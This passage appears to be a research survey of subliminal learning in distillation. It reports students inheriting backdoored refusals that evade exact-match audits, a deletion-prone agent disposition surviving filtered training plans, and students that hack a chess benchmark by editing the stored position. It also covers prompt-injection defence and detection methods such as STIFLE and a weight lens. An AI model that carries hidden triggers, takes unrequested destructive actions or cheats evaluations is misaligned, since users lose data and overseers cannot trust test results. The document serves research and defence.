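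The teachers refused at least 98.5% of triggered prompts. Students trained on sampled text refused 1.72% on average, slightly less than the 2.19% of the original models, while soft-label students refused 20.47%. A Gemma-4B student trained on soft labels for everyday answers refused the most, at 85.5%. With the other three triggers, the same kind of student refused between 41.5% and 46.0%. These students refused only 3% to 4% of prompts without the trigger, so they had learned to refuse in response to the trigger, not just to refuse more often.

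Most of these figures come from a single training run, and the 85.5% could change considerably if the run were repeated. The gap between the two losses is more reliable, because it appears for all four students and both kinds of text.

The ability to answer test questions transferred under both losses. The average GPQA score rose from 26.25% to 29.42% with sampled number lists and to 28.15% with soft labels for the lists. With everyday answers, it rose to 31.06% under either loss. These gains are small, and training on an ordinary teacher's outputs produced part of them. For Qwen3-0.6B and sampled number lists, the student of the benchmark-trained teacher scored 1.52 points higher than the student of the ordinary teacher, a difference of three questions out of 198.

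ARC-Challenge gives better evidence because the benchmark-trained teacher had not trained on the questions in the test. Qwen3-0.6B scored 56.31% after training on number lists from that teacher and 47.44% after training on lists from the ordinary one, so it must have picked up some skill at the task rather than memorised answers. The Gemma students hardly improved on ARC-Challenge, and a few got slightly worse. The larger one scored 89% before training, so it had little room to improve.

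### Refusals that exact matching missed

The usual measure of a backdoor counts a reply only if it contains the exact sentence that the teacher learned to give. By this measure, every student in the experiment scored 0%, including the one that refused 85.5% of triggered prompts. The students had learned to refuse with different wording. Some gave a standard safety refusal to a harmless request, and others claimed not to understand the question.

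Mansurov and colleagues therefore had a language model judge whether each reply was a refusal. Its verdicts matched a human reader's on 49 of 50 sampled replies. For the teachers, which do repeat the learned sentence, the refusal rate it found was within one percentage point of the rate from exact matching.

Of 60 refusals by Qwen3-1.7B students trained on soft labels, the stated reason was the trigger in 14, for example because the reply treated it as a typing error. A user would easily mistake such a reply for a sensible check of the request. The original models answered the same prompts, so the trigger's oddness alone cannot explain the refusals.

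The researchers also measured how likely each student was to produce the exact sentence after a trigger. The highest average log-probability was −0.58 per token. At that rate, a 20-token sentence would have a probability of about e^(−11.6), or 1 in 100,000, which is why exact matching found nothing.

Sampled text also had some effect on this measurement. For Gemma-4B, sampled everyday answers raised the log-probability from −3.20 to −1.38 per token, although the student refused no more often than before. The increase may be a trace of the backdoor that was too weak to change the student's behaviour. But there was no control student, and training on any teacher's answers might have had the same effect.

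### A condition learned from number lists

In Mansurov and colleagues' experiment, the soft labels could include the teacher's probabilities for refusal words, much as Tang and colleagues' soft labels included "bear". *Beyond Owls* describes an experiment that ruled this out. The researchers trained three Qwen3.5-9B teachers to answer in French when the prompt gave a female name and in English otherwise. The teachers answered in French for 95.5% of prompts with female names and never for other prompts.

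Each teacher then wrote number lists, and a student with the original weights trained on about 90,000 of them with soft labels. The labels covered only the 29 tokens that can occur in a valid list. The student therefore saw no names or French, and the loss excluded the teacher's probability for every French word.

The students still answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of prompts with male names or no name. The rate was 20.2% for female names that the teachers had not trained on, and 17.3% when the researchers changed the wording around the name. The students had learned a general rule, though not reliably. The rates in the three runs were 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8%, so the result of a single run could be misleading.

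The set-up favoured transfer in two ways that a developer would be unlikely to copy by accident. The researchers kept only the half of the lists that were most typical of the teacher compared with the original model. They also trained low-rank adapters in the attention layers only. When they put adapters of the same rank in the other layers too, at most 1.0% of the answers were in French. With rank-1 adapters in all layers, 3.5% were. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that more constrained students pick up more of a hidden preference.

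The condition also passed through sampled tokens, but this took 4.5 million lists, 50 times as many as with soft labels. The student first answered a prompt with a female name in French only after about 3.4 million examples. The rate of French answers to such prompts peaked at 17.0% and was 8.5% at the end of training, while the rate for all other prompts stayed at 0.0%. The factor of 50 is only a rough guide, because this was a single run with a different kind of adapter and a teacher whose habit came from a steering vector.

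Mansurov and colleagues concluded that sampled text did not transmit their backdoor at all. This fits their results, but each of their students trained on only 3,000 examples. The French experiment would have led to the same conclusion if it had stopped at 3 million.

### A skill that depends on every detail of the prompt

A trigger is a simple rule in which one feature of the prompt changes one feature of the answer. *Beyond Owls* also tested a much more complicated rule, a small neural network with 420 random weights that turns four numbers into four others. Because the weights were random, no language model could have learned this rule before. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needed 50,000 examples to learn it well enough to serve as the teacher.

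The teacher then continued lists of words and answered everyday instructions. The researchers removed digits and anything related to the task from both the text and the soft labels, and trained students on 260,000 of these outputs. They scored the students' predictions with

R² = 1 − Σ(ŷ − y)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the correct output, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average output. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

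The teacher scored 0.92, the soft-label student 0.38 and the sampled-text student 0.00. The sampled-text student had still learned the format of the answers, though not the rule for computing them. It always answered with four whole numbers, while the original model did so for only 0.1% of the inputs.

A simple linear formula fitted to the task scores 0.27, so the soft-label student seems to have learned more than a linear approximation. This part of the result is fragile. The main text reports the most successful of three random networks, and for the other two, the students scored 0.21 and 0.25, just below the linear formulas for those networks. The evidence that some of the rule passed through soft labels is much stronger, because all three students clearly beat guessing the average.

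No system prompt the researchers tried could replace the training. Even with 128 worked examples in the prompt, the original model did worse than guessing the average. The researchers therefore optimised a steering vector directly on 48,000 examples of the task and compared it with the student, which had seen none of them. They also tested both on inputs halfway between whole numbers and on inputs written out as words.

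| R² | Whole numbers | Halfway between | Written as words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Soft-label student | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Optimised steering vector | 0.39 | 0.11 | −0.13 |
| Linear formula | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The vector matched the student on ordinary inputs but did much worse on the unfamiliar ones. The student had therefore learned something more general than the vector, which limits the account that subliminal learning builds a steering vector into the student. However, the optimised vector acted at only one layer and on the last token of the prompt, so a more flexible form of steering might have matched the student more closely.

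Sampled text was enough to transfer an ability the model already partly had. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B correctly counted how often a letter occurs in a list of words 27.3% of the time. After training on 11,000 everyday answers from a teacher that had been trained on counting, a student scored 44.1%, while a control student scored 26.6%. When both teacher and student used attention-only adapters, the student scored 59.8%. That student also got 11.1% right when the correct count was between 11 and 15, beyond the range its teacher was trained on. A steering vector optimised for the task scored 48.8% within that range and 0.0% beyond it.

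The difference between these two tasks suggests that sampled text strengthens what a model can already do more easily than it teaches the model something new. Many unwanted dispositions, such as flattery, are things a model can already do.

### Why samples say so little about a rare condition

A student that starts from the original weights has nothing to learn wherever the teacher's probabilities match its own. When the training prompts don't contain the trigger, transfer therefore depends on how the backdoor changes the teacher's probabilities on ordinary prompts. These changes can be tiny. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to have a narrow hidden loyalty. On ordinary chats, the models' predictions differed from the original model's by less than 0.006 nats per token, and most audits missed the loyalty.

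Suppose a teacher refuses when a prompt contains a trigger, and that this slightly affects its answers to other prompts. The probability that it starts an answer with "Sorry" is 0.004 when a prompt slightly resembles a triggered one, and 0.002 otherwise. With soft labels, the student receives both probabilities after training on one prompt of each kind. From the difference, it can begin to learn what makes a refusal more likely, just as Hinton and colleagues' student learned about 3s.

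With sampled text, as with the two bird-loving teachers, the student needs many more examples. With 1,000 prompts of each kind, there would be about four refusals for one kind and two for the other, a difference that could easily be chance. With 100,000 of each, there would be about 400 and 200. A broad ability is easier to learn from samples because it changes the teacher's choices in many places.

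Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, proved a version of this for generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. They compared students trained on a teacher's probabilities with students trained on single labels. Both approach the same solution, but the updates of the second group are noisier. If x is the full input, v the part that the student sees and y the label, the extra noise has a covariance of at least

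E[Var(y | x) v vᵀ].

This is zero only if the input fully determines the label. A language model is much more complicated and can reach many different solutions, so the theorem does not guarantee that its students would reach the same one.

### How noise hides the weaker parts of a trait

In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared training on a teacher's probabilities (soft labels) with training on its sampled tokens. They used a known steering vector, Δ(T), to give teachers made from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B a liking for an animal. The student could change only its own vector, Δ(S), so the researchers could check how closely the two matched. The student recovered the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred number lists with soft labels, but still fell well short with tens of thousands of lists of sampled tokens.

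The two losses gave nearly the same first update, and the gap opened only as training went on. Chen and colleagues explain this with an approximation. At each step, sampled tokens push the student's vector in the direction

F(Δ(T) − Δ(S)) − ξ.

The matrix F describes how strongly each part of the vector affects the predicted numbers. The noise ξ comes from using sampled tokens instead of probabilities and has a covariance of about F/N, where N is the number of tokens. With soft labels, ξ is zero.

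Suppose one part of the vector affects the numbers with strength λ. The signal for this part is λ times what remains to be learned, so training in effect divides by λ to recover the true value. This also divides the noise, which has a standard deviation of √(λ/N) for N tokens, and leaves an error of about 1/√(λN). With 10,000 tokens, the error is 0.01 when λ = 1 and 0.1 when λ = 0.01. The weaker part would need 100 times as many tokens for the same precision.

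Longer training on the same samples does not help, because the noise in them stays the same. With 500 lists, the student's error was lowest after 100 updates and then grew. With 8,000 lists, it kept falling until update 880. New replies to the same 500 prompts helped as much as replies to new prompts, so the students had needed more samples from the teacher rather than more varied prompts. This also explains why Dong and colleagues found that more distinct lists strengthened a preference even when the amount of training stayed the same.

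Chen and colleagues tested only animal preferences, and their students could change far less than an ordinary fine-tuned model. But a rule about names in prompts presumably has very little effect on number lists, so most of it would lie in parts with a small λ. The French experiment is consistent with this. With soft labels, 90,000 lists were enough to pass on the rule, while with sampled tokens it took millions. Conditional behaviour therefore passes less easily through sampled text, but it can still pass.

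### When the training prompts contain the trigger

The advantage of soft labels shrinks if the trigger occurs in the training prompts, because the teacher's text then shows the triggered behaviour. *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026; not the OPSA group) reports results with the trigger in 2% of the prompts. The student showed the triggered behaviour in 56.7% of tests after training on sampled text, 61.7% with soft labels and 89.2% with on-policy distillation. The runs varied too much to tell whether the first two figures really differ.

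In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in a safety edit. Their teachers refused harmful requests more reliably than the students did, but complied when a trigger was present. On-policy distillation made the students safer on ordinary prompts but also passed on the backdoor. A developer running only the usual safety tests would have judged the edit a success.

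Here too, the triggered behaviour appeared earlier in most settings when the teacher supplied scores for several likely tokens than when it supplied a score only for the token the student had written. In some runs, it appeared only late in training, so a short trial could have missed it even if the developer had known the trigger.

### Triggers already in the model

The student in a self-distilled safety edit starts with any hidden trigger the current model already has. Training the student on sampled text instead of soft labels therefore offers little protection against that trigger.

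Further training can weaken a hidden trigger even when no one knows what the trigger is. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained them further on 10,000 harmless chat answers. Misaligned answers to the standard questions almost disappeared, and when the prompt included the coding format, they fell to about 0.4%. But the remaining misalignment did not show up when the standard questions were asked without that format.

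A developer who still has a version of the model from before it had the trigger can do better by training that version on text sampled from the newer model. Mansurov and colleagues' results suggest that the older version would learn some useful skills without acquiring the trigger. The French experiment suggests that this protection weakens as the dataset grows, but a developer who wants to transfer as much skill as possible has a reason to make the dataset large.

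## Agents that inherit a readiness to take unsafe actions

So far the students have shown their dispositions in what they wrote. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file system or a customer database. It chooses an action, sees the result and chooses the next one. With the right permissions, it can wrongly delete a customer's account, whereas a chatbot can only give bad advice to delete it.

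### Learning from recorded tool use

Agent distillation trains a student on records of a teacher agent's work instead of its conversation. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that adapts a program to a new version of a library. The agent replaces an outdated function everywhere, finds that this breaks something else, undoes the change, makes a smaller fix and reruns the tests. The record contains every command, result and file change, so a student can learn how to recover from a mistake as well as what the finished code looks like. Developers use such records to build cheaper agents and to copy skills from commercial models whose weights they can't obtain.

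When the student is a language model, the usual method is sampled-text distillation that leaves observations out of the loss. *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (2025) does this with records that repeat a cycle of thought, action and observation. The observations stay in the context, so the student learns to respond to observations such as file contents, but not to predict them.

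### A preference for deletion

A developer who distrusts a teacher could remove every record that contains a dangerous command. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether that is enough. Their main procedure was:

1. Fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks, such as dealing with a spam account, each paired with a one-line plan that deletes something. This model is the teacher.
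2. Have the teacher write 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as listing files or producing reports. The prompt offers the full menu of tools, including destructive ones.
3. Discard every plan that names a destructive tool or matches one of 25 word patterns, which range from "delete" and "purge" to "clean" and "trash".
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of Llama on the remaining plans.
5. Give this student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as an account with unusual login activity, and record whether its first real action is destructive. It could instead archive a file, suspend an account or flag something for review.

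One plan that passed the filter was "Use the generate_report() tool to record the load test results." On average, only 145 plans passed, each about 11 words long.

In the first environment, the student writes a plan that is not executed. In the second, the software executes each tool call on simulated files and accounts and returns the result, for up to eight turns. Looking things up there does not count as the first action.

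One kind of control student learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other, the format-matched control, learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible one.

| Model | Destructive first action, plan only | Destructive first action, calls executed | Episodes that ended in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
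| Random-task control | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Format-matched control | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of deletion-prone teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

With plans only, the student chose destruction 34.3 points more often than the original model. Part of this increase was unrelated to deletion, since the random-task control also rose by 15.2 points. Dang and colleagues think short plans teach a model to commit immediately to one action, which is sometimes destructive. When agents could investigate first, both controls stayed close to the original model, but the student of the deletion-prone teacher still chose destruction 20.0 points more often than the format-matched control.

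That control isn't neutral, because its teacher had learned to prefer reversible actions and may have passed on some caution. But the random-task control had almost the same rate when calls were executed (5.1%), so the choice of control makes little difference to the result.

When the prompt forbade destruction, all but one group of students acted destructively in 0% to 3% of trials, and the remaining group did so in 14.1%. Their general ability also changed little, so a developer who tested only whether the agent follows rules and solves problems would probably have approved it.

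### Large differences between seeds

The 35.5% average comes from three training seeds with widely varying rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. Each seed had its own teacher, and the filter kept 64, 245 and 127 of each teacher's 400 plans, respectively, so the student with the least training data had the highest rate.

One explanation is that a teacher with a stronger tendency to delete writes more plans that the filter rejects, and also passes on more of that tendency through the plans that remain. Dang and colleagues suggest that the selection of surviving tasks might also carry a signal, which nobody could find by reading plans one at a time. However, the filter kept most of the data in their experiments with 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, and those students still chose destructive actions 29.3 and 16.2 points more often than the original models.

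Stricter checking of individual plans did not help. A language model told to flag any hint of destruction found one call to a purging tool that the word filter had missed. After the plan containing that call was removed, the average over three seeds was 41.8%, slightly higher than before. The student whose training set had included the plan rose from 8.8% to 27.8%, more likely because training was unstable than because the bad example had been helping.

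Missed examples can matter in other cases. *Countdown-Code* (2026) fine-tuned models on about 15,600 samples, 1.2% of which openly exploited a flaw in how a puzzle was scored. That small share strongly affected how much the models cheated in later reinforcement learning. Copying visible cheating is ordinary imitation, but the result shows that a trait may grow after distillation has finished.

The visible choices in the filtered plans don't explain the deletion habit either. The deletion-prone teacher's remaining plans used less consequential tools than the format-matched control's, so a student that copied them should have become more careful. Dang and colleagues could not find what transmits the habit. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but there was no matching control, so the rise could be a general effect of training on short plans.

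### Permissions, reversible actions and a trigger

Dang and colleagues studied three other traits. The first was a preference for `chmod`, a shell command that changes who may use a file, over alternatives such as changing the file's owner. After training on plans that never mentioned `chmod`, the Llama-8B student chose it first in 30% of cases, compared with 5% for the original model. The test had only 20 tasks, so the estimate is rough at best.

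The second trait was a preference for `chmod 777`, which lets every user read, change and run a file. The filter replaced each such setting with a stricter one. On TerminalBench, a set of realistic shell tasks, the student used `chmod 777` first in 2 of the 26 tasks where it changed permissions. The original model never did. Dang and colleagues don't base any claim on so few cases.

The last trait was a preference for reversible actions. On tasks where deletion was the correct response, the student chose a reversible action in 82.7% of trials, compared with 1.0% for the original model. But the filter removed only destructive plans, so the student may have learned the preference from visible evidence of it in the training data.

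The result was different when Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to choose destructive actions only if a certain phrase appeared. The teacher's three versions chose them in 18.4%, 34.8% and 64.4% of tasks with the phrase, and in 6.0%, 11.6% and 7.4% of tasks without it. The phrase changed their students' rates by −0.6, 0.2 and −1.0 percentage points, so the condition did not transfer.

Dang and colleagues point out that the teacher had learned the rule rather weakly. The amount of data may also matter. Transferring the rule about French and female names to a student took millions of sampled number lists, while these students had at most a few hundred short plans.

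### Cheating at chess after training on numbers

In Dang and colleagues' experiment, the plans were about files and accounts, and the training prompts listed the destructive tools. The chess experiment in *Beyond Owls* removed this connection between the training data and the unsafe actions. It used ctfish, a benchmark in which an agent plays against a chess program and can win only by cheating, for instance by editing the stored position.

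The teacher was Qwen3.6-27B with a steering vector that made it cheat. To find the vector, the researchers added 16 random changes to the current version, played eight games with each, and moved the vector towards the changes that scored best. Each game's score was

r = win + escalation/6,

where win is 1 or 0 and escalation is a language model's rating, from 0 to 6, of how far the agent went towards hacking. After 11 rounds, the steered model tried to cheat in every game and won 90.6% of them.

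The steered model then continued number lists with its reasoning mode off. Three students that started from the original weights trained on 100,000 of these lists with soft labels. As in the French experiment, the soft labels covered only the tokens that a valid list can contain. Neither the text nor the tokens used in the loss included any words about chess, files or cheating.

The students later played with reasoning on and up to 100 steps per game. They tried to hack in 62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0% of episodes, an average of 58.3%, compared with 10.9% for the original model. They won 43.2% of their games. The wins are especially good evidence because each one required a successful hack and didn't depend on a judge's opinion.

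The two controls rule out different explanations:

- One student trained on lists from the unsteered model. If training on numbers had damaged the model's good behaviour, this student would have cheated more as well.
- Three students trained on lists from teachers with random steering vectors of the same strength. If lists from any disturbed teacher encouraged cheating, these students would have shown it.

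Neither group cheated in more than 7.3% of episodes, so the students of the cheating teacher had learned something specific to its vector. This could be a habit of hacking chess games or a broader willingness to break rules, and the chess test can't distinguish the two.

Each student's rate comes from only 64 episodes. The lowest, 50.0%, has a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 62%. The original model cheated in 7 of 64 episodes, which gives an interval of about 5% to 21%. The increase is therefore clear, but the students may not really differ from one another, and the controls may not really be more honest than the original model. All three students also learned from the same steered teacher. Dang and colleagues' results varied widely between teachers, and the chess experiment does not show how much another vector would have transferred.

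### Actions compared with answers

Tests in conversation are weak evidence about what an agent will do. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models harmful requests in chat and then similar requests with tools available. Of the requests a model had refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call. The requests in the second set named specific tools, so the change in wording may explain part of the difference. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes a more direct contradiction, in which a model refuses a request in its text while carrying it out through a tool call.

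The agent experiments show that an inherited disposition can affect a whole sequence of actions, including ones that change files or accounts, which the studies of bad advice and business dilemmas had left open. They also show that testing a single stated action can exaggerate a problem. In Dang and colleagues' random-task control, the rate was 16.4% for single stated actions and 5.1% in practice.

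The chess students' disposition survived a change of setting, even though their training lists contained no tools, reasoning or game. In contrast, Nief and colleagues' student lost its preference for wolves under a different system prompt. The two experiments differ in model, loss and type of teacher, so they don't show which of these lets a disposition survive such a change. But a developer can't assume that a disposition will appear only in conversations that resemble the training data.

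Both environments were designed to make bad behaviour possible and easy to count, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a deployed agent would delete something or cheat. Both experiments trained the students with low-rank adapters, and neither tested full fine-tuning.

### A self-distilled safety edit for agents

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) already uses self-distillation as a safety edit for agents, training them to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that the agent reads. A frozen copy of the model first solves a task without any attack, and the researchers store its next-token probabilities. The student then receives the same record, sometimes with an attack inserted into a tool's output, and learns to match the stored probabilities by minimizing the forward KL. The teacher's advantage here is that its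 prompt never contains the attack.

On Gemma-4-12B-it, the success rate of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark fell from 39.5% to 1.0%, while the share of tasks the model completed when there was no attack barely changed, from 84.5% to 83.5%. On 500 ordinary questions, a student trained with this loss was only 0.0010 nats from the original model.

This closeness helps preserve useful abilities, but it also tends to preserve bad habits, because the student starts in full agreement with its teacher on records without an attack. If the original agent tends to delete suspicious files, the method trains the student to keep doing so, even during an attack meant to distract it. Dhouib and colleagues acknowledge that their method preserves the original model's undesirable behaviour and call it a defence against attacks, not a general safety intervention.

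The edit can also change behaviour it doesn't target. Gemma's score on WorkBench, a test of office tasks without attacks, rose from 55.9 to 61.5. Dhouib and colleagues suggest that the student benefited from practice on records of successful work. But a student learns little from matching its own probabilities on clean records, so the records with attacks probably contributed. This change was welcome, but the same process could affect an unwanted habit.

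Dhouib and colleagues measured resistance to attacks, tool use and general ability, but did not plant an unwanted disposition and track it through the edit. No published study appears to have done this for an agent. It is also unknown whether a teacher altered only by a safety instruction would pass on side effects in its actions, because the teachers in the deletion and chess experiments were deliberately trained to behave badly. Dang and colleagues have released their code and tasks, so a researcher could recreate one of their deletion-prone students, train it to resist prompt injection and count how many episodes still end in a destructive action.

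## Finding an unknown disposition in weight changes and training data

Dang and colleagues could count destructive actions because they had planted the preference for deletion themselves. A developer checking an ordinary safety edit doesn't know which behavior to count. They can test for familiar faults such as flattery and cheating, but not for every possible disposition. Several methods from 2026 therefore search the student's weights or its training data for a disposition that nobody has specified in advance.

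### Comparing several students of one teacher

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called STIFLE, which relies on an expected difference between dispositions and abilities. A teacher model's love of owls should slightly affect everything it writes, while its skill at arithmetic affects its maths solutions much more than its news summaries. If several students learn from different kinds of text by the same teacher, a change that appears equally in all of them may be the disposition.

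The procedure is:

1. Have the teacher write several datasets, each for a different task.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset.
3. Subtract the starting weights from each copy's final weights. This gives one update, Δⱼ, for each of the m datasets.
4. Compute the average update, Δ̄, and the scatter matrix

   S = (1/m) Σⱼ (Δⱼ − Δ̄)(Δⱼ − Δ̄)ᵀ,

   which records how much the updates vary in each direction.
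5. Compute S⁻¹Δ̄ and scale it to length one. The result, û, is the estimated direction of the disposition in weight space.

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to one task, but it keeps abilities that several tasks share, which are usually larger than the disposition. If the directions vary independently, multiplying by S⁻¹ divides each direction's average by its variance, which reduces the influence of these shared abilities.

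Suppose there are four datasets and only two directions matter, one for the disposition and a perpendicular one for an ability. The table shows how far each update moves along each direction.

| Direction | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Mean | Variance | Mean ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Ability | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 16 | 0.31 |

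The average update points mostly in the direction of the ability, and the disposition makes up only about 4% (1/26) of its squared length. After the division, the disposition makes up more than 99.99%.

### Assumptions and error bound

Egan and colleagues prove that the method works under three assumptions:

- The disposition appears in every update with the same sign, and more consistently than any shared ability.
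- The tasks don't require the disposition, so its strength is uncorrelated with the strength of any ability across datasets.
- The datasets are varied enough that their task-specific parts cancel in the average and fluctuate independently of everything else.

They measure the inconsistency of a direction v by

ρ(v) = variance(v) / mean(v)².

In the example, ρ is 0.01 for the disposition and 16/25 = 0.64 for the ability. Let ρ₁ be the highest inconsistency that the disposition can have and ρ₂ the lowest that any ability can have. If the abilities make up at least as much of the average update as the disposition does, then

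share of û's squared length that points away from the disposition ≤ (ρ₁/ρ₂)² + a small error,

where the small error depends on how nearly the assumptions about independence and cancellation hold. In the example, the bound is (0.01/0.64)² ≈ 0.00024. The actual share is about 0.00001. It is smaller because a direction's weight in the estimate, mean divided by variance, equals 1/(ρ × mean). An ability with a large mean therefore gets less weight than a smaller one that is equally inconsistent.

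The first assumption is the hardest to justify. Egan and colleagues base it partly on Cloud and colleagues' one-step theorem, but that theorem doesn't establish that different datasets move the student equally far. It also doesn't cover the teachers in the STIFLE experiments, which had the student's own weights and an instruction.

### Nine animals and ten tasks

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and nine animals, including cats, owls and the pegasus. For each animal, a teacher instructed to love it wrote datasets for ten tasks. Three of the tasks (number lists, code and maths solutions) came from Cloud and colleagues' work. The other seven were new and included lists of people's names, lists of minerals, answers to common-sense questions and news summaries.

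A word filter and a language-model judge removed references to the animal. The judge even rejected every "Lionel", "Leo" and "Leon" among the names written by the lion-loving teacher. Each student's rank-8 adapter was then trained on up to 10,000 of the remaining examples.

Preferences transferred through all ten tasks, but unevenly. Lists of names transferred all nine preferences strongly. Through news summaries, the preference for whales reached nearly 100%, while the one for giraffes did not transfer at all. This unevenness is a reason for caution about the first assumption, but it doesn't refute it, because an update can contain a disposition too weak to show in behaviour.

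Egan and colleagues tested the estimate on a student that had played no part in producing it. They computed û from nine of the ten updates for an animal and edited the tenth, Δ:

new weights = starting weights + Δ − α⟨Δ, û⟩û.

Here ⟨Δ, û⟩ is the length of the update along û, and α sets how much of that part to remove, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. For each task except coding, some value of α up to 1 removed the preference while the student kept its performance. Coding had no suitable performance measure, so there the experiment shows only that the preference went away.

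The held-out student is important because the method uses only nine updates. The adapters have about 20 million weights, and in a space that large even nine unrelated updates almost always move equally far along some direction. Agreement among the nine is therefore weak evidence of a disposition. The same direction also controls the preference in the held-out tenth student, which is much better evidence.

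### Putting a name to the direction

A direction in weight space is a long list of numbers, so the developer still has to find out what it does. Egan and colleagues suggest raising α far above 1 and reading what the model writes. With α between about 5 and 8, the model brought up the animal even when asked for its least favourite animal or for the capital of France. At higher values, it wrote gibberish.

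This seems odd, because any α above 1 reverses the model's movement along û. At α = 6, the model is five times as far along û as the original student, but in the opposite direction, so one might expect it to avoid owls. Perhaps û represents the topic of owls more than a liking for them.

Egan and colleagues call this a first step towards interpretation. They already knew which animal to look for and counted its mentions, which is easier than recognising an unknown disposition in strange text. Choosing α for removal also requires a test for the disposition, so only the search works without knowing what to look for. Even so, this is an advance on defences that require knowing the trait from the start.

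### When the most consistent direction is harmless

STIFLE always returns some direction, whether or not the teacher has an unwanted disposition. Egan and colleagues accept this and describe the method as a screening procedure. If amplifying the direction changes nothing, they conclude that no disposition satisfying their assumptions was transferred. But they used students of neutral teachers only to confirm that preferences had transferred, and did not report what STIFLE returns for those students.

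The formula also suggests that a trivial habit could hide a serious one. Suppose the teacher in the example also has a harmless punctuation quirk that is half as strong as the disposition and equally consistent relative to its strength, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.0025. Its weight in the estimate is 0.5/0.0025 = 200, twice that of the disposition, so a developer who amplified this mixture might notice only the punctuation.

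In a safety edit, the intended change is likely to be consistent too. If refusals have a mean of 5 and the same inconsistency as the disposition, their variance is 0.25 and their weight is 20. The estimate would mix the disposition with some of the refusals, so removing it could undo part of the edit. Egan and colleagues' teachers differed from the base model only in a preference for an animal, so the experiments did not test for this problem.

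They argue that a disposition which transfers erratically is less dangerous because the student won't show it reliably. This seems right for preferences, but a hidden trigger can do harm even if it works only rarely. All their datasets came from teachers with the same instruction throughout, and they leave triggers to future work.

The need for several training runs is a practical limit. Training ten small adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model takes little compute, but a developer also needs the teacher itself, or ten varied datasets from it. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, presents a method that needs only one initial run. They take the top singular vectors of the update from that run, which are the input and output directions along which it acts most strongly.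 They then repeat the fine-tuning and block any further change along that pair of directions.

In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code, this removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the improvement at the task. In a small model trained on bad medical advice, it cut misalignment about fivefold. However, the proof assumes that the unwanted factor makes up most of the update, while STIFLE is designed for updates made up mostly of abilities. The training data also contained visibly bad answers, so these were not cases of subliminal learning. The approach might extend to hidden preferences, because Nief and colleagues found that at adapter ranks below 64, the first singular vector alone reproduced most of the effect of training on number lists.

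### Reading words from one update

A second kind of search produces words directly. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* introduces the weight lens, which measures how strongly a student's weight update writes in the direction of each word in a long list.

To get the direction for "cat", the researchers average the original model's activations at the end of four phrases such as "This is a cat". They subtract the average for the other candidate words and scale the result to length one, which gives τ(w) for a word w. The word's score is

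s(w) = Σₘ ‖τ(w)ᵀ ΔWₘ‖²,

where ΔWₘ is the change to weight matrix m, and the sum covers matrices whose output goes straight into the model's main stream of activations. A high score means that the update can push activations strongly towards the model's representation of that word.

The main test used 30 students of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that handles text and images. Each was trained on 100,000 number lists from a teacher with a preference for one of three animals or one of three colours. The lens ranked 12,688 English words for each student, placing the teacher's preferred animal or colour first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. For the other six, it ranked a closely related word first, "kitten" for the cat students and "turquoise" for one teal student.

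Asking the students worked less well than using the lens. Out of 30 possible answers, the lens ranked the correct one first for 25 students. Ranking the answers by how much their log-probability had risen above the original model's did so for only 5. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) helps explain the difference, since a teacher with a preference for emerald can raise a student's log-probability for "green" more than for "emerald".

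The lens ranks some word first even for a student without a trait, so the researchers compared each score with those of ten neutral students, whose teacher had no special instruction. With the full word list, this comparison perfectly separated the neutral students from 54 students with a trait. STIFLE would benefit from a similar check.

The lens did worse when the teacher's trait was a hatred of something. For 19 students of teachers with a hatred of owls, cats or crimson, the trait's name never reached the top ten, and words such as "coward" and "stressful" ranked highly instead. A modified version of the lens ranked "disgusting" first for all 19. When the researchers removed the direction of each top word in turn and read the next, the trait's name appeared within 20 words for 10 students. The lens can therefore detect an attitude as well as a topic, but its output then needs more interpretation,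 and a readiness to cheat might show up as several vague words that nobody connects.

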